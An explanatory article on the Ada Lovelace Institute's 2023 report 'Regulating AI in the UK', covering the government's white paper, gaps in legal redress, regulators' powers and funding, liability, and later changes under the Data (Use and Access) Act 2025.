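# The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 report "Regulating AI in the UK"

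## The March 2023 white paper and the origins of the report

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, published *Regulating AI in the UK* in July 2023. The report assesses the British government's plan for governing artificial intelligence (AI), which the government had set out four months earlier in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). A white paper announces a policy and invites comments before any legislation. This one proposed no new regulator and, initially, no new law. Existing regulators would apply five broad principles to AI in the fields they already supervised, with help from a few coordinating functions inside government. The Institute accepted the general shape of the plan but doubted that it would protect people as it stood, and made 18 recommendations for improving it.

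### The law in early 2023

Britain had no general law on AI at the time, so a company that built or used an AI system had to work out which existing laws applied. Some of these laws apply in every sector. The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which Britain kept from its years in the European Union, governs the use of personal data, and the Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, sex or disability. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces equality law. Both are cross-cutting regulators, meaning that each enforces a single body of law across the whole economy. Other rules apply to only one sector. For instance, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees medical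 devices, including some software.

To show why this arrangement troubled businesses, the government used a fictional insurer, "AI Fairness Insurance Limited", that wants an algorithm to set its premiums. The firm might have to comply with data protection law, equality law, consumer law and the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, with little help in working out how they fit together. A large insurer can pay lawyers to work this out, but most digital technology businesses in Britain employ fewer than 50 people, and industry had warned ministers that incoherent rules could drive smaller businesses out of the market.

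The Ada Lovelace Institute partly agreed with this diagnosis. It accepted that the patchwork of rules raised costs and discouraged companies from using AI, but added that confused rules also make AI systems more likely to fail or be misused in ways that hurt people. The government had put less weight on this risk.

### What the government proposed

Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented the white paper to Parliament on 29 March 2023. It followed a shorter policy paper from July 2022, which had drawn more than 130 responses. The government described AI by two traits rather than defining it in law: adaptivity (a system learns patterns that its makers may not be able to explain) and autonomy (it can make decisions without a person's ongoing control). Regulators would judge particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. In the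 government's example, a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps with medical diagnosis.

The five principles that regulators were to apply build on an earlier set from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely, and the people responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
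- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the right people should know when and why an organisation is using AI, and should be able to understand its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life.
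- Contestability and redress: people should, where appropriate, be able to challenge a harmful AI decision. Redress means a practical way for a harmed person to do so, or to obtain compensation.

The UK Government gave none of these principles legal force, arguing that "rigid and onerous" requirements could hold back innovation and that legislation would make it slower to respond as the technology changed. The effect was clearest for the last principle, because ministers said their approach would not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage.

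The government expected to place a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles after an initial period, "when parliamentary time allows". This duty would oblige regulators to take the principles into account but not to enforce them, and the government said that a regulator could consider a principle and decide that its sector needed no action. Ministers would not introduce the duty at all if monitoring showed that the voluntary version was working.

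The government called this monitoring one of its "central functions". Officials would track how well the whole framework was working, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, help regulators interpret the principles consistently, and scan for new developments. They would also support sandboxes (schemes in which regulators work closely with a company to help it get a product to market), inform businesses and the public, and keep British rules compatible with those abroad. The government would carry out these functions at first, though ministers said an independent body might take them over later.

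### The government's case

Ministers argued that clear rules could help build trust in AI. They reasoned that people who distrust AI will avoid it, companies will then hesitate to adopt it, and the country will lose the benefits. But they opposed legislating early, because the technology was changing quickly and they felt they didn't yet understand its risks well. They drew on a recent review by Sir Patrick Vallance, which had warned that a rush to regulate AI could stifle innovation.

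The government also argued that existing regulators were better placed to judge AI's risks in their own sectors. The FCA understands lending and the MHRA understands medical devices, so each can tell a trivial use of AI from a dangerous one. Even within critical infrastructure, the government pointed out, some uses, such as spotting scratches on machinery, might carry little risk. A regulator close to the sector can also weigh the harm of not using AI, which matters in healthcare and heavy industry, where an unused tool might have prevented an injury. The government said a new AI regulator covering every sector would "introduce complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with the existing expert regulators.

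The European Union's proposed AI Act, which the Institute expected to become law in 2024, would ban applications that posed an unacceptable risk, strictly regulate high-risk ones and place lighter requirements on the rest. The British government, by contrast, refused to assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies in advance.

Flexibility is a serious argument for the non-statutory approach, but it depends heavily on monitoring. Ministers promised to act if the evidence showed that voluntary principles were not enough, yet they planned to publish their first evaluation 12 months or more after the white paper. Industry had strongly backed the approach, but the government already had some evidence of its limits, because some regulators had said that they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles.

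### The Taskforce and the summit

Two more initiatives followed before the Institute reported. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, on which other organisations build many different products. The companies that develop such models are said to be "upstream", and the organisations that build on them or use the results are "downstream". Ministers had already mentioned the Taskforce in the white paper, where its job was to build British capability and harness the benefits of these models. By the summer the emphasis had moved. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, was to chair it, with a mandate to "lead vital AI safety research", and it would take over the advisory work of the AI Council, an expert committee whose five-year term had ended. (The Taskforce is the ancestor of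 today's AI Security Institute.)

In June the government announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety in the autumn. It wanted leading countries, technology companies and researchers to agree on how to evaluate, monitor and reduce the risks of AI.

The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed both, on the condition that "AI safety" cover a wide range of harms. These included accidents, such as a self-driving car crash or a biased sift of job applications; deliberate misuse, such as generating misinformation; structural harms, such as changes to jobs or to democratic institutions; and harms further up the supply chain, such as poor working conditions or the improper use of personal data to train a model. Commentators were then arguing over whether to worry about these harms or about extreme risks to humanity. The Institute thought this disagreement mattered less than it seemed, because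 dealing with either would require much the same institutions, especially regulators able to scrutinise developers further up the supply chain. It also warned that international agreements would do little unless countries had domestic rules strong enough to change how companies behave, and that Britain would have little credibility as a leader on AI without such rules of its own.

### The Institute and its 2021 proposals

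The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018 and still funded it in 2023. The Foundation's partners in setting it up included the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the Royal Society, the Wellcome Trust and techUK, a trade body for technology companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's stated mission is to ensure that data and AI "work for people and society", and it pays particular attention to who benefits from a technology and who is harmed by it.

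The Institute had been pressing the government on AI regulation well before the white paper. In September 2021 ministers promised to publish their position early the next year, and that November the Institute tried to influence it with *Regulate to innovate* (Farmer and Parker, 2021). Farmer and Parker rejected the idea that regulation is the enemy of innovation, comparing good regulation to a car's brakes, which let the driver go faster safely. They asked for statutory rules on AI across all fields, a central function to oversee those rules, and a code of practice from each regulator for its own sector. They said regulators would need more money, formal ways to share staff and intelligence, and perhaps new powers. They also wanted stronger protection for the journalists, academics and whistleblowers who uncover problems that regulators miss.

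Farmer and Parker used the terms *ex ante* and *ex post*, which the Institute used again in 2023. *Ex ante* rules apply before a harm happens and are meant to prevent it, like a safety test that a product must pass before sale. *Ex post* remedies apply afterwards, like a right to compensation.

In its 2023 report the Institute credited the government with adopting several of these ideas, including central functions and "domain-neutral statutory rules". The credit for statutory rules was too generous. The white paper followed the 2021 proposal in setting principles that applied across every domain, but it did not give them statutory force, as the Institute explained a few pages later.

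### Who wrote the 2023 report, and from what evidence

The report names Matt Davies as its author, "with substantive contributions from Michael Birtwistle and Octavia Reeve". It draws on two roundtables, desk research, the Institute's earlier work, three research papers that the government's Office for AI had commissioned, and a legal analysis that the Institute commissioned from the law firm AWO. Roundtable participants included the AI companies DeepMind and Hugging Face, the Trades Union Congress, the consumer group Which?, the ICO, the EHRC, the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Office for AI, which had helped to produce the white paper. The Institute made clear that attendance did not amount to endorsement.

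The remaining source, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), surveyed 4,010 adults in Great Britain in November and December 2022. The researchers expected questions about "AI" in general to produce vague answers, so they asked about 17 specific uses, from unlocking a phone with one's face to autonomous weapons. They then asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, letting respondents choose as many options as they liked. The most popular answer was laws and regulations, chosen by 62%, followed by a clear procedure for appealing to a human against an AI decision, chosen by 59%. When asked who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely, 41% named an independent regulator.

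These figures support the Institute's case, though a little less directly than its summary that most people "support regulation of AI" implies. The 62% were saying what would make them more comfortable, which is not quite the same as demanding legislation. A regulator was the most popular of seven possible answers, at 41%, but most people did not choose it even though they could pick two. Among those aged 18 to 24, 43% put the responsibility on the companies that develop AI, compared with 17% of people over 55. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the fieldwork began, so the survey mostly records opinion from before the public had heard much about the models that made the Institute's report feel urgent.

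A second wave, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), partly filled that gap. It surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024, by which time 40% of the public had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

| | 2022 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations would make them more comfortable | 62% | 72% |
| Procedures for appealing AI decisions would do so | 59% | 65% |
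| An independent regulator should be most responsible for safe use | 41% | 58% |
| Concerned about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits | 44% | 59% |

When asked who should be responsible, 58% also chose the companies developing AI, the same share as chose an independent regulator. And 88% considered it important for ministers or regulators, rather than companies alone, to be able to halt an AI product that might do serious harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned against reading too much into changes between the survey waves, because it had questioned different people each time, drawn the sample differently and added Northern Ireland. Still, nothing in the results suggests that familiarity with chatbots had made the public less keen on rules.

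In a separate Institute poll from late 2025, 89% backed an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier 41%, because it is much easier to approve of a regulator than to choose it over six alternatives.

### Coverage, capability and urgency

The Ada Lovelace Institute assessed the government's plan by asking what it would take for the plan's own five principles to reduce harm and give people redress. It chose three tests and grouped its 18 recommendations under them.

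The report makes five recommendations on coverage, its test of whether the principles would take effect across the entire economy. A plan that relies on existing regulators can cover only the areas they regulate, and the government had acknowledged that some AI risks fall in the gaps between their remits.

The seven recommendations on capability concern the people who would have to make the principles work. Regulators need legal powers, money and technical staff, and the Institute extended the test to charities, trade unions, consumer groups and others who hold companies to account from outside. Ministers had also conceded some of this after finding gaps in AI expertise and organisational capacity at many regulators.

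The last six recommendations concern urgency, meaning whether protection would arrive soon enough. The Institute expected the first version of the framework to be in place by mid-2024. It argued that by then new and risky models would already be part of everyday products and services, and bad practices would be harder to undo.

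## Gaps in legal protection and routes to redress

The white paper left it to existing regulators to apply the five principles, so no one applies them in fields without a regulator. "Regulating AI in the UK" bases its argument about coverage on this gap. Britain developed strong oversight of sectors such as finance and medicines long before the current wave of AI, and these sectors overlap only partly with the areas where AI poses serious risks. Much of the economy has neither rules to prevent harm nor a remedy afterwards, but finance has both. The FCA can add the principles to the rules that firms already follow, and if a customer is still harmed, the Financial Ombudsman Service settles complaints free of charge.

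### Where no regulator is in charge

The Institute described four kinds of gap:

- Recruitment and employment. No regulator monitors these comprehensively, even inside regulated sectors. The FCA watches how a bank lends, but that doesn't mean anyone is watching the software that sifts the bank's job applications.
- Public services such as policing and education, where the network of regulators is uneven.
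- Central government departments. Often no regulator directly oversees work such as paying benefits or detecting tax fraud, although departments already use AI extensively to prevent fraud.
- Parts of the private sector with no regulator of their own, such as retail.

Data protection and equality law still apply in these fields, and public bodies also have duties under human rights and administrative law. But no regulator has a clear view of each field as a whole, so oversight falls to the ICO and the EHRC.

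Other organisations saw the same problem. *Computer Weekly* reported that the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) had described the routes to redress under the white paper as a patchwork of sector-specific mechanisms. In *Hurt first, fix later*, the legal charity Public Law Project argued that the framework would inherit the gaps in existing regulation and so miss some high-impact uses of AI.

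### AWO's three scenarios

To find out what the gaps would mean for individuals, the Institute commissioned the law firm AWO to analyse three hypothetical cases. In the first, an employer uses AI to manage workers' shifts. In the second, a lender uses AI to analyse biometric data (measurements of the body, such as a face or voice) as part of a mortgage application. In the third, the Department for Work and Pensions advises people on benefits through a chatbot built on a foundation model. AWO had to assume that the government would carry out its white paper and that Parliament would pass the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, then under debate, without further changes.

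AWO asked five questions about each case, ranging from prevention to remedy. Alex Lawrence-Archer, a solicitor at the firm, explained the reasoning in Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, saying that people need rules, strong regulators, rights to redress and realistic ways to enforce those rights.

| | Shift management | Mortgage assessment | Benefits chatbot |
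|---|---|---|---|
| Must the organisation consider legal requirements in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator be likely to prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person find out about the harm and prove it? | Low/medium | Poor | Poor |
| Does the person have a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is it practical to enforce that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

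The worker has the hardest time getting a remedy. Data protection and equality law put some limits on the shift software, but they don't address every harm or stop the employer from using the software. To enforce data protection rights, the worker has to bring a civil claim. An employment tribunal can hear some cases, but only if the worker has the right employment status or can rely on a protected characteristic such as race or disability. The tribunal offers no protection if the software only makes the job worse.

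The benefits claimant advised by a chatbot has less protection before harm occurs and more afterwards. Data protection law probably doesn't rule out the chatbot, the government's guidance on AI in public bodies is non-binding, and no one monitors whether departments follow it. Only the ICO could intervene, and AWO noted that it regulates public bodies lightly. After the harm, the claimant can appeal against a benefit decision, complain through the DWP's own scheme for poor administration, and then go to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. AWO considered these routes practical, though the DWP scheme may not cover all the losses caused by bad advice.

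The mortgage applicant is best protected because a sector regulator, the FCA, has rules that apply alongside the general law. AWO thought that these rules and the general law together might forbid the lender from using the tool as described. The FCA supervises one sector, has strong enforcement powers, and can learn of problems through "super-complaints", which consumer bodies bring on behalf of many people. If the lender still harms the applicant, the applicant can rely on the FCA's rules as well as general law, and can take the dispute to the ombudsman for free.

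However, a free ombudsman is little help to applicants who don't know they have been harmed. AWO rated this applicant's chance of discovering and proving the harm as poor, which is worse than the worker's rating, because the algorithm's logic is so opaque.

AWO concluded that it was unrealistic to expect the ICO and the EHRC to enforce the law thoroughly enough to protect people reliably from AI harms. It blamed their limited powers, resources and information, but added that they "have not always made full use of the powers they have." People must then go to court, which is slow and expensive. At an Institute workshop, civil society experts said that backlogs in underfunded courts and tribunals often prevent people from getting redress at all.

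### How far the scenarios support the argument

The Institute summarised the analysis as showing that safeguards for AI-assisted decisions "don't properly protect people". Three hypothetical cases can't support a claim that broad. One well-chosen case can show that the law has a gap, but no number of hypothetical cases can show how many people the gap affects or how badly it harms them.

The Institute chose the three cases, paid for the analysis and had AWO at its roundtables. Two of the cases come from its own list of gaps, and the third comes from a sector it had already cited as well regulated. No case dealt with policing, schools, shops or hiring, so the argument about those areas rests on the Institute's own reasoning. The comparison between sectors is also a little unfair, because the mortgage case involved biometric data. Data protection law treats some uses of such data more strictly,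 which may partly explain the applicant's better rating on advance requirements.

AWO's findings about enforcement would mostly stand without the assumption about the data protection bill, because the bill didn't create the cost of going to court, the narrow scope of employment tribunals or the ICO's limited resources. The ratings for advance requirements depend more on the bill's text.

An ICO report on automated decisions in recruitment, published in March 2026, has since provided real evidence of one of the gaps. Many organisations claimed that a person reviewed the software's decisions, which would take those decisions outside the special rules on automation, but the review was often superficial or inconsistent, according to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*. Applicants often didn't know that software had made the decision. AWO had identified this problem in its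 invented cases, although those concerned shifts rather than hiring.

Later criticism of the ICO also supports AWO's doubts about it. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported a threat of legal action against the regulator, which critics accused of ignoring thousands of complaints. These are accusations, but they concern the body that people in unregulated sectors depend on most.

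One objection is that more law might not help. According to Computer Weekly, regulators told a parliamentary committee that the Equality Act already largely covers AI discrimination and that they mainly lack capacity. This fits AWO's view of enforcement, but it doesn't address the worker whose conditions get worse without any discrimination.

### New rights, an ombudsman and a backstop regulator

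Four of the five coverage recommendations try to close these gaps directly. In recommendation 2, the Institute asked the government to review what the UK GDPR and the Equality Act offer people affected by AI, and to legislate where they fall short. Its main example was biometrics. The Institute had already commissioned a legal review, led by the barrister Matthew Ryder, and convened a council of 50 members of the public. It concluded that people did not accept the technology without conditions and safeguards that the law failed to provide. Computer Weekly noted that the government maintained a comprehensive framework already existed.

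In Recommendation 3, the Institute called for a single statement of the rights people can expect when they deal with AI or with an organisation that uses it. The government was planning joint guidance from regulators, but mainly for businesses. The Institute cited the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" as one model, which has no legal force but sets out existing protections in one place. Such a statement would be useful and would cost little to produce, but the mortgage applicant couldn't use it to find out whether an algorithm had treated them unfairly.

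Recommendation 4, an AI ombudsman, was the most original of the five. The Institute noted that the government planned to give businesses an advisory service and a sandbox to help them follow the rules, but people harmed by AI had no equivalent. An ombudsman would be a single point of contact for people harmed as citizens, consumers or workers. It would help resolve their complaints, refer them to the right regulator when it could not, and tell the government what kinds of harm were occurring. The Institute proposed a pilot, at what it called a relatively modest cost.

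AWO's ratings support the idea. AWO rated redress as practical in both cases where the person could turn to an ombudsman, and as impractical in the case without one. Experience in finance also suggests that an ombudsman can learn about AI from the complaints it receives. Harris (2026), chief operating officer of the Financial Ombudsman Service, wrote in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* that the service sees AI's effects through real complaints rather than as abstract trends.

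But the proposal didn't settle whether the AI ombudsman would act for individuals or judge their complaints. The Institute wanted it to have "a mandate to represent the individual", while citing financial services as a place where ombudsmen had worked well. The Financial Ombudsman Service decides impartially between the customer and the firm, and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. Companies would be unlikely to accept binding rulings from a body that represented the other side. The Institute also didn't say whether the AI ombudsman's decisions would bind anyone. A pilot could start with advice and referrals, but these would help the shift worker much less than binding decisions, because the worker's main obstacle is having to sue.

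The Institute believed these changes, along with a rethink of the data protection bill, would provide only a "minimum viable standard" of protection. The five principles set a higher standard, so recommendation 5 asked the government to set out how they would apply where no regulator was clearly responsible, including across the public sector. The government could widen the remits of existing regulators or create a "backstop regulator", linked to the ombudsman, to enforce the principles where other regulators did not.

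The backstop partly avoids the government's objection that a new AI regulator would clash with existing ones, because it would cover only areas that they don't. Someone would still have to decide which areas those are, for example when a bank uses AI to hire staff. Public Law Project wanted a broader solution, a specialist regulator that would oversee all AI and help people obtain redress.

The government later tried to address recruitment with guidance called *Responsible AI in Recruitment*. It lists questions for employers to ask before buying an AI system, such as what the system is for, and links good practice to the AI principles. This meets part of recommendation 5 by explaining what the principles mean in a field without a regulator, but guidance can't settle who would enforce them there.

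### Article 22 and the 2023 bill

Recommendation 1 was the most pressing because Parliament was already considering the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. The white paper relied on existing law, and the Institute objected that the government was weakening that law at the same time.

The Ada Lovelace Institute was particularly worried that the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would weaken Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Article 22 stopped organisations from making fully automated decisions about people that had legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. Such decisions were allowed only if they were necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The bill would have lifted this ban for many types of decision and instead required safeguards, such as a way to contest the result. The Institute considered this a lower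 level of protection.

According to the Institute, besides changing Article 22, the bill would have removed the obligation to carry out a data protection impact assessment, which examines a project's risks before people's data is used. Most other parts of the accountability framework would have applied only to high-risk uses, and the ICO would have lost some of its freedom to issue guidance independently of ministers. The government aimed to reduce the burden of data protection law on businesses.

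The bill was still in the House of Lords when Rishi Sunak called a general election for July 2024, and it lapsed when that Parliament ended. The new Labour government introduced a replacement, which became the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

### What the 2025 Act changed

Labour kept the central change to automated decisions. The Act replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in it. An organisation may now make significant decisions this way if it has safeguards that:

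- give the person information about the decision;
- let the person make representations about it;
- let the person obtain human intervention from the organisation;
- let the person contest the decision.

A stricter rule remains for special category data, which includes health and ethnicity data and biometric data used to identify someone. Here the organisation needs the person's explicit consent. Without it, the decision must be necessary for a contract or have a basis in law, and using the data must also be in the substantial public interest.

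The Act makes an exception for the police, who may skip the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The Institute had listed policing among the gaps, so much now depends on how thorough that reconsideration is.

The government described the new rules as a "more permissive framework", according to Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they were meant to make fully automated decisions easier. An organisation no longer has to fit an ordinary decision into one of the three old exceptions, and can sometimes rely on its own "legitimate interests" instead. The government also considered economic growth in its approach to the regulator. In January 2026, two cabinet ministers asked the regulator for a plan to enable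 safe AI-powered innovation, building on its earlier growth commitments, according to the ICO (2026).

There is a reasonable case for the change. The old ban protected people less than it appeared to if organisations could avoid it by having someone glance at the software's output, as the recruitment findings suggest some did. The new rules also require organisations to tell people about these decisions. But an employer can still avoid the safeguards by claiming that a person was involved, and an applicant who doesn't know about the software would struggle to dispute that claim.

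Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO describing the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". In the Institute's terms, this shifts some protection from ex ante to ex post, but AWO had found that people often struggle to discover a harm or enforce their rights afterwards. The challenge also goes first to the organisation that made the decision, so the change makes an independent route to redress more valuable than it was in 2023.

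The three people in AWO's scenarios would probably fare differently under the Act. The mortgage applicant may still benefit from the stricter rule if the lender uses biometric data to identify people. The worker would lose the old ban and gain a right to challenge the employer, if a shift allocation counts as a significant decision. The benefits claimant may gain nothing, because a chatbot that only gives advice might not be making a decision.

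Recommendation 1 still did better than this suggests. The Institute had singled out the accountability framework, and the 2025 Act left out the plans to scrap impact assessments and curb the ICO's independence over guidance. The Institute can't take much of the credit, as Mondaq's *UK data protection and privacy reform goes live* attributes the narrower reform to worries about "adequacy", the European Commission's finding that Britain protects personal data well enough for it to flow freely from the EU.

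### The rules in late 2026

Organisations have had to follow the new articles since February 2026, but the ICO has not finished its guidance on them. It published a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and took comments until 29 May. Regulations that came into force on 12 May also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, as Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* reported.

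The code should carry more weight than the guidance. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) expects that courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, although the regulations place no new duties on businesses. Ministers can also specify, with Parliament's approval but without a new Act, what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect under the articles, which could tighten or loosen the rules.

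On 30 September 2026 a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions with the same powers, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Six weeks later, *AdTech 3.0* (Information Commission, 2026) still listed the Commission's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

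## Powers for regulators and rules for foundation models

Even a regulator that clearly covers a field may be unable to apply the five principles there. The Ada Lovelace Institute addressed this problem under its second test, capability. Its third test, urgency, is mostly about foundation models.

### A duty that regulators could satisfy on paper

Parliament sets each regulator's objectives in statute, whereas ministers issued the five principles only as policy. The Institute saw a "strong possibility" that regulators would have to play down or even ignore the principles where they seemed to conflict with those objectives. For example, if a regulator had a statutory duty to keep prices low, and making companies explain their algorithms would raise prices, it would have to follow the statute.

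The government's answer was that it might later introduce a duty for regulators to have regard to the principles. This would at least settle whether regulators may consider them. But the Institute pointed out that a regulator could satisfy the duty by telling ministers it had considered the principles, or by offering minimal evidence that they came up when it set its strategy. Michael Birtwistle, who contributed to the report, told Tech Monitor that the white paper offered only the prospect of a "minimal duty".

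In recommendation 6 the Institute asked for the duty anyway, with three additions:

- Regulators would report their progress to Parliament against set measures.
- They would publish open data, so that others could judge whether the framework was reducing the risks that the government had identified.
- A formal process would cover risks that existing regulation handles badly. Regulators or the central functions would notify the government, which would have to consider each risk and respond, ideally with some of this in public.

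With these additions, a regulator could still lawfully decide that its sector needed no action, but Parliament could see that decision and ask why. The third addition may be the most useful, because it puts pressure on ministers when a regulator lacks the power to deal with a problem.

None of this removes the conflict the Institute started from, since a regulator can have regard to a principle and still put its statutory objectives first. The Institute was also a little inconsistent, because it wrote of "mandating regulators to implement the AI principles", a much stronger obligation than the one in its recommendation. In the New Statesman, it said it was still researching the options between a minimal duty and the EU's detailed product-safety rules.

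*New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), a later study for the Institute, compared the regulation of AI with that of medicines, finance and climate. It concluded that giving regulators extra objectives, such as promoting innovation or competitiveness, can compromise safety without much benefit to the public.

### Powers over companies

To audit an AI system, a regulator needs access to its code, data and technical infrastructure. Some regulators can't compel companies to provide this access, and the Institute cited education regulators as an example. If marking software seemed to treat some pupils unfairly, an education regulator might need the supplier's voluntary cooperation to find out why.

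Recommendation 7 was to explore a common set of powers for all regulators. Regulators could demand information from companies that develop, deploy or use AI, and make those companies publish it where appropriate. The Institute also suggested that companies notify regulators when they start developing higher-risk systems, and that individuals get a right to more meaningful information about decisions that affect them, including partly automated ones. That right would help people like AWO's mortgage applicant, who had little chance of discovering the harm.

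The more ambitious part of the recommendation was to give regulators ex ante power over developers. Regulators could in theory set safety requirements for an AI tool before its sale, but the Institute doubted that they could do so in practice. Many regulators focus on outcomes, so they look at a technology only when someone sells or uses it.

In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) called the government's general approach of leaving AI to sector regulators pragmatic, but they also wanted those regulators to have stronger powers, more capacity and better coordination.

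### Who should pay for harm

The UK Government had said it was "too soon" to decide who should be liable when AI causes harm. It feared that putting too much liability on businesses that only use AI might discourage them from using it, and that holding model developers responsible for everything others do with their models could hamper innovation.

The Institute replied, in effect, that someone will bear the risk in the meantime. Companies can divide it by contract, but market forces may shift it to the smaller businesses and users at the end of the supply chain. This would be particularly bad for Britain, whose AI industry is stronger in products and services built on models than in the models. Recommendation 8 was therefore to clarify the law, and perhaps redistribute liability, so that the companies best able to reduce a risk have a financial reason to do so.

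It can be hard to work out which companies those are. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), which the Institute published a month before its report, describes several arrangements. In one, a company buys a complete AI system and trains it further on its own data. The buyer has changed the system, but still can't assess the risks without knowing how the seller trained and tested it. In another, the customer only sends queries to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. Only the developer can change the model, so Brown thought that a regulator with the necessary power could put the main responsibility on the developer.

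Sometimes no company is in full control. A review in Jotwell of work by the legal and computing scholars Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh notes that others have argued for strict liability because of this problem. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm without anyone having to prove it was at fault. The Institute wanted liability to fall "proportionately" along the chain, but it didn't choose between strict liability and a fault-based rule, or explain how to divide the cost when several companies contributed to the same harm.

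### How much money regulators need

In recommendation 9, the Institute asked the government to dramatically increase regulators' funding for AI, starting with cross-cutting regulators such as the ICO and the EHRC. It said annual funding for regulating civil nuclear power, aviation, medicines, road and rail was "in the region of tens of millions of pounds, if not higher", and argued that governing AI would be a challenge on a similar scale.

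This comparison is limited because the Institute named no regulator's budget and did not estimate what AI regulation would cost. It also left unclear whether it meant tens of millions for each regulator or for all of them together. The work being funded differs too. A nuclear operator needs a site licence, and inspectors examine its safety arrangements in detail. Most British regulators had no comparable job on AI, and would get one only if the government acted on recommendation 7.

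Funding differs as well. The Office for Nuclear Regulation recovers its costs by charging the organisations it regulates, although it has begun to review the arrangement, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). It can identify them because they hold licences, but AI has no such list of licence holders, and its users include shops, councils and schools. The government could charge the few companies that develop foundation models, but Gilbert + Tobin's *Rethinking the UK's approach to AI regulation*, a law firm's summary of the Institute's 2024 research, warns that levies might give industry more leverage over regulators. Relying on taxpayers is also risky, because cuts to the medicines regulator's funding left it vulnerable to pressure from drug companies to speed up reviews. Davies and Smakman accepted that the sectors they studied "do not map neatly onto AI regulation".

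The comparison supports the claim that a few extra specialists would not be enough, but not a particular budget. The Foundation Model Taskforce is arguably better evidence for the Institute's point. The government had found £100 million for it, but the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells observed that most of the new activity and investment bypassed the overstretched regulators who were supposed to apply the principles.

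### Scrutiny from outside government

In Recommendation 10, the Institute called for formal, funded channels through which charities, trade unions and consumer groups could take part in regulation, the Taskforce and the summit. It cited Open Banking, a scheme for sharing bank customers' data, which was praised for putting civil society representatives on expert groups but criticised for not funding their participation. The Institute warned that some civil society groups get most of their money from large companies and may not be independent. Recommendation 11 extended the support to local groups, such as union branches, that help people report harms and seek redress.

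Recommendation 12 was to support technical standards and "assurance", meaning checks such as audits and impact assessments that give others reason to trust a system. The government could encourage these through its purchasing, for example by requiring suppliers to assess their systems' risks. But the Institute worried that ministers would expect too much of a young assurance industry. Davies and Smakman later added that regulators and independent bodies should lead the design of the tests, because companies that set their own can game them.

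### One faulty model, many products

The Institute accepted that the government's timetable of at least a year would normally be reasonable, but foundation models made the circumstances unusual. Developers had already built them into the search engine Bing, Microsoft's office software, the language-learning service Duolingo Max and the game AI Dungeon, and other businesses could add one to their own services through an API.

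The Ada Lovelace Institute divided the supply chain into six layers, running from upstream to downstream:

1. Compute: a company provides the processing power for training.
2. Data: a company gathers training data on a large scale.
3. Model developer: a company designs and trains the foundation model.
4. Host: the developer or a cloud provider lets others download the model or reach it through an API.
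5. Application developer: a company builds a product on the model, sometimes after fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular task).
6. User: a person or organisation uses the product.

A single company may occupy several layers. Sector regulators mostly deal with the last two, while a fault can begin in any of them.

In one of Brown's examples of the difficulty, a company makes a tool that looks for cancer in lung X-rays. It buys a voice recognition model from another company so that the tool can add doctors' spoken comments to the patient's report. The MHRA assesses the tool, and hospitals use it.

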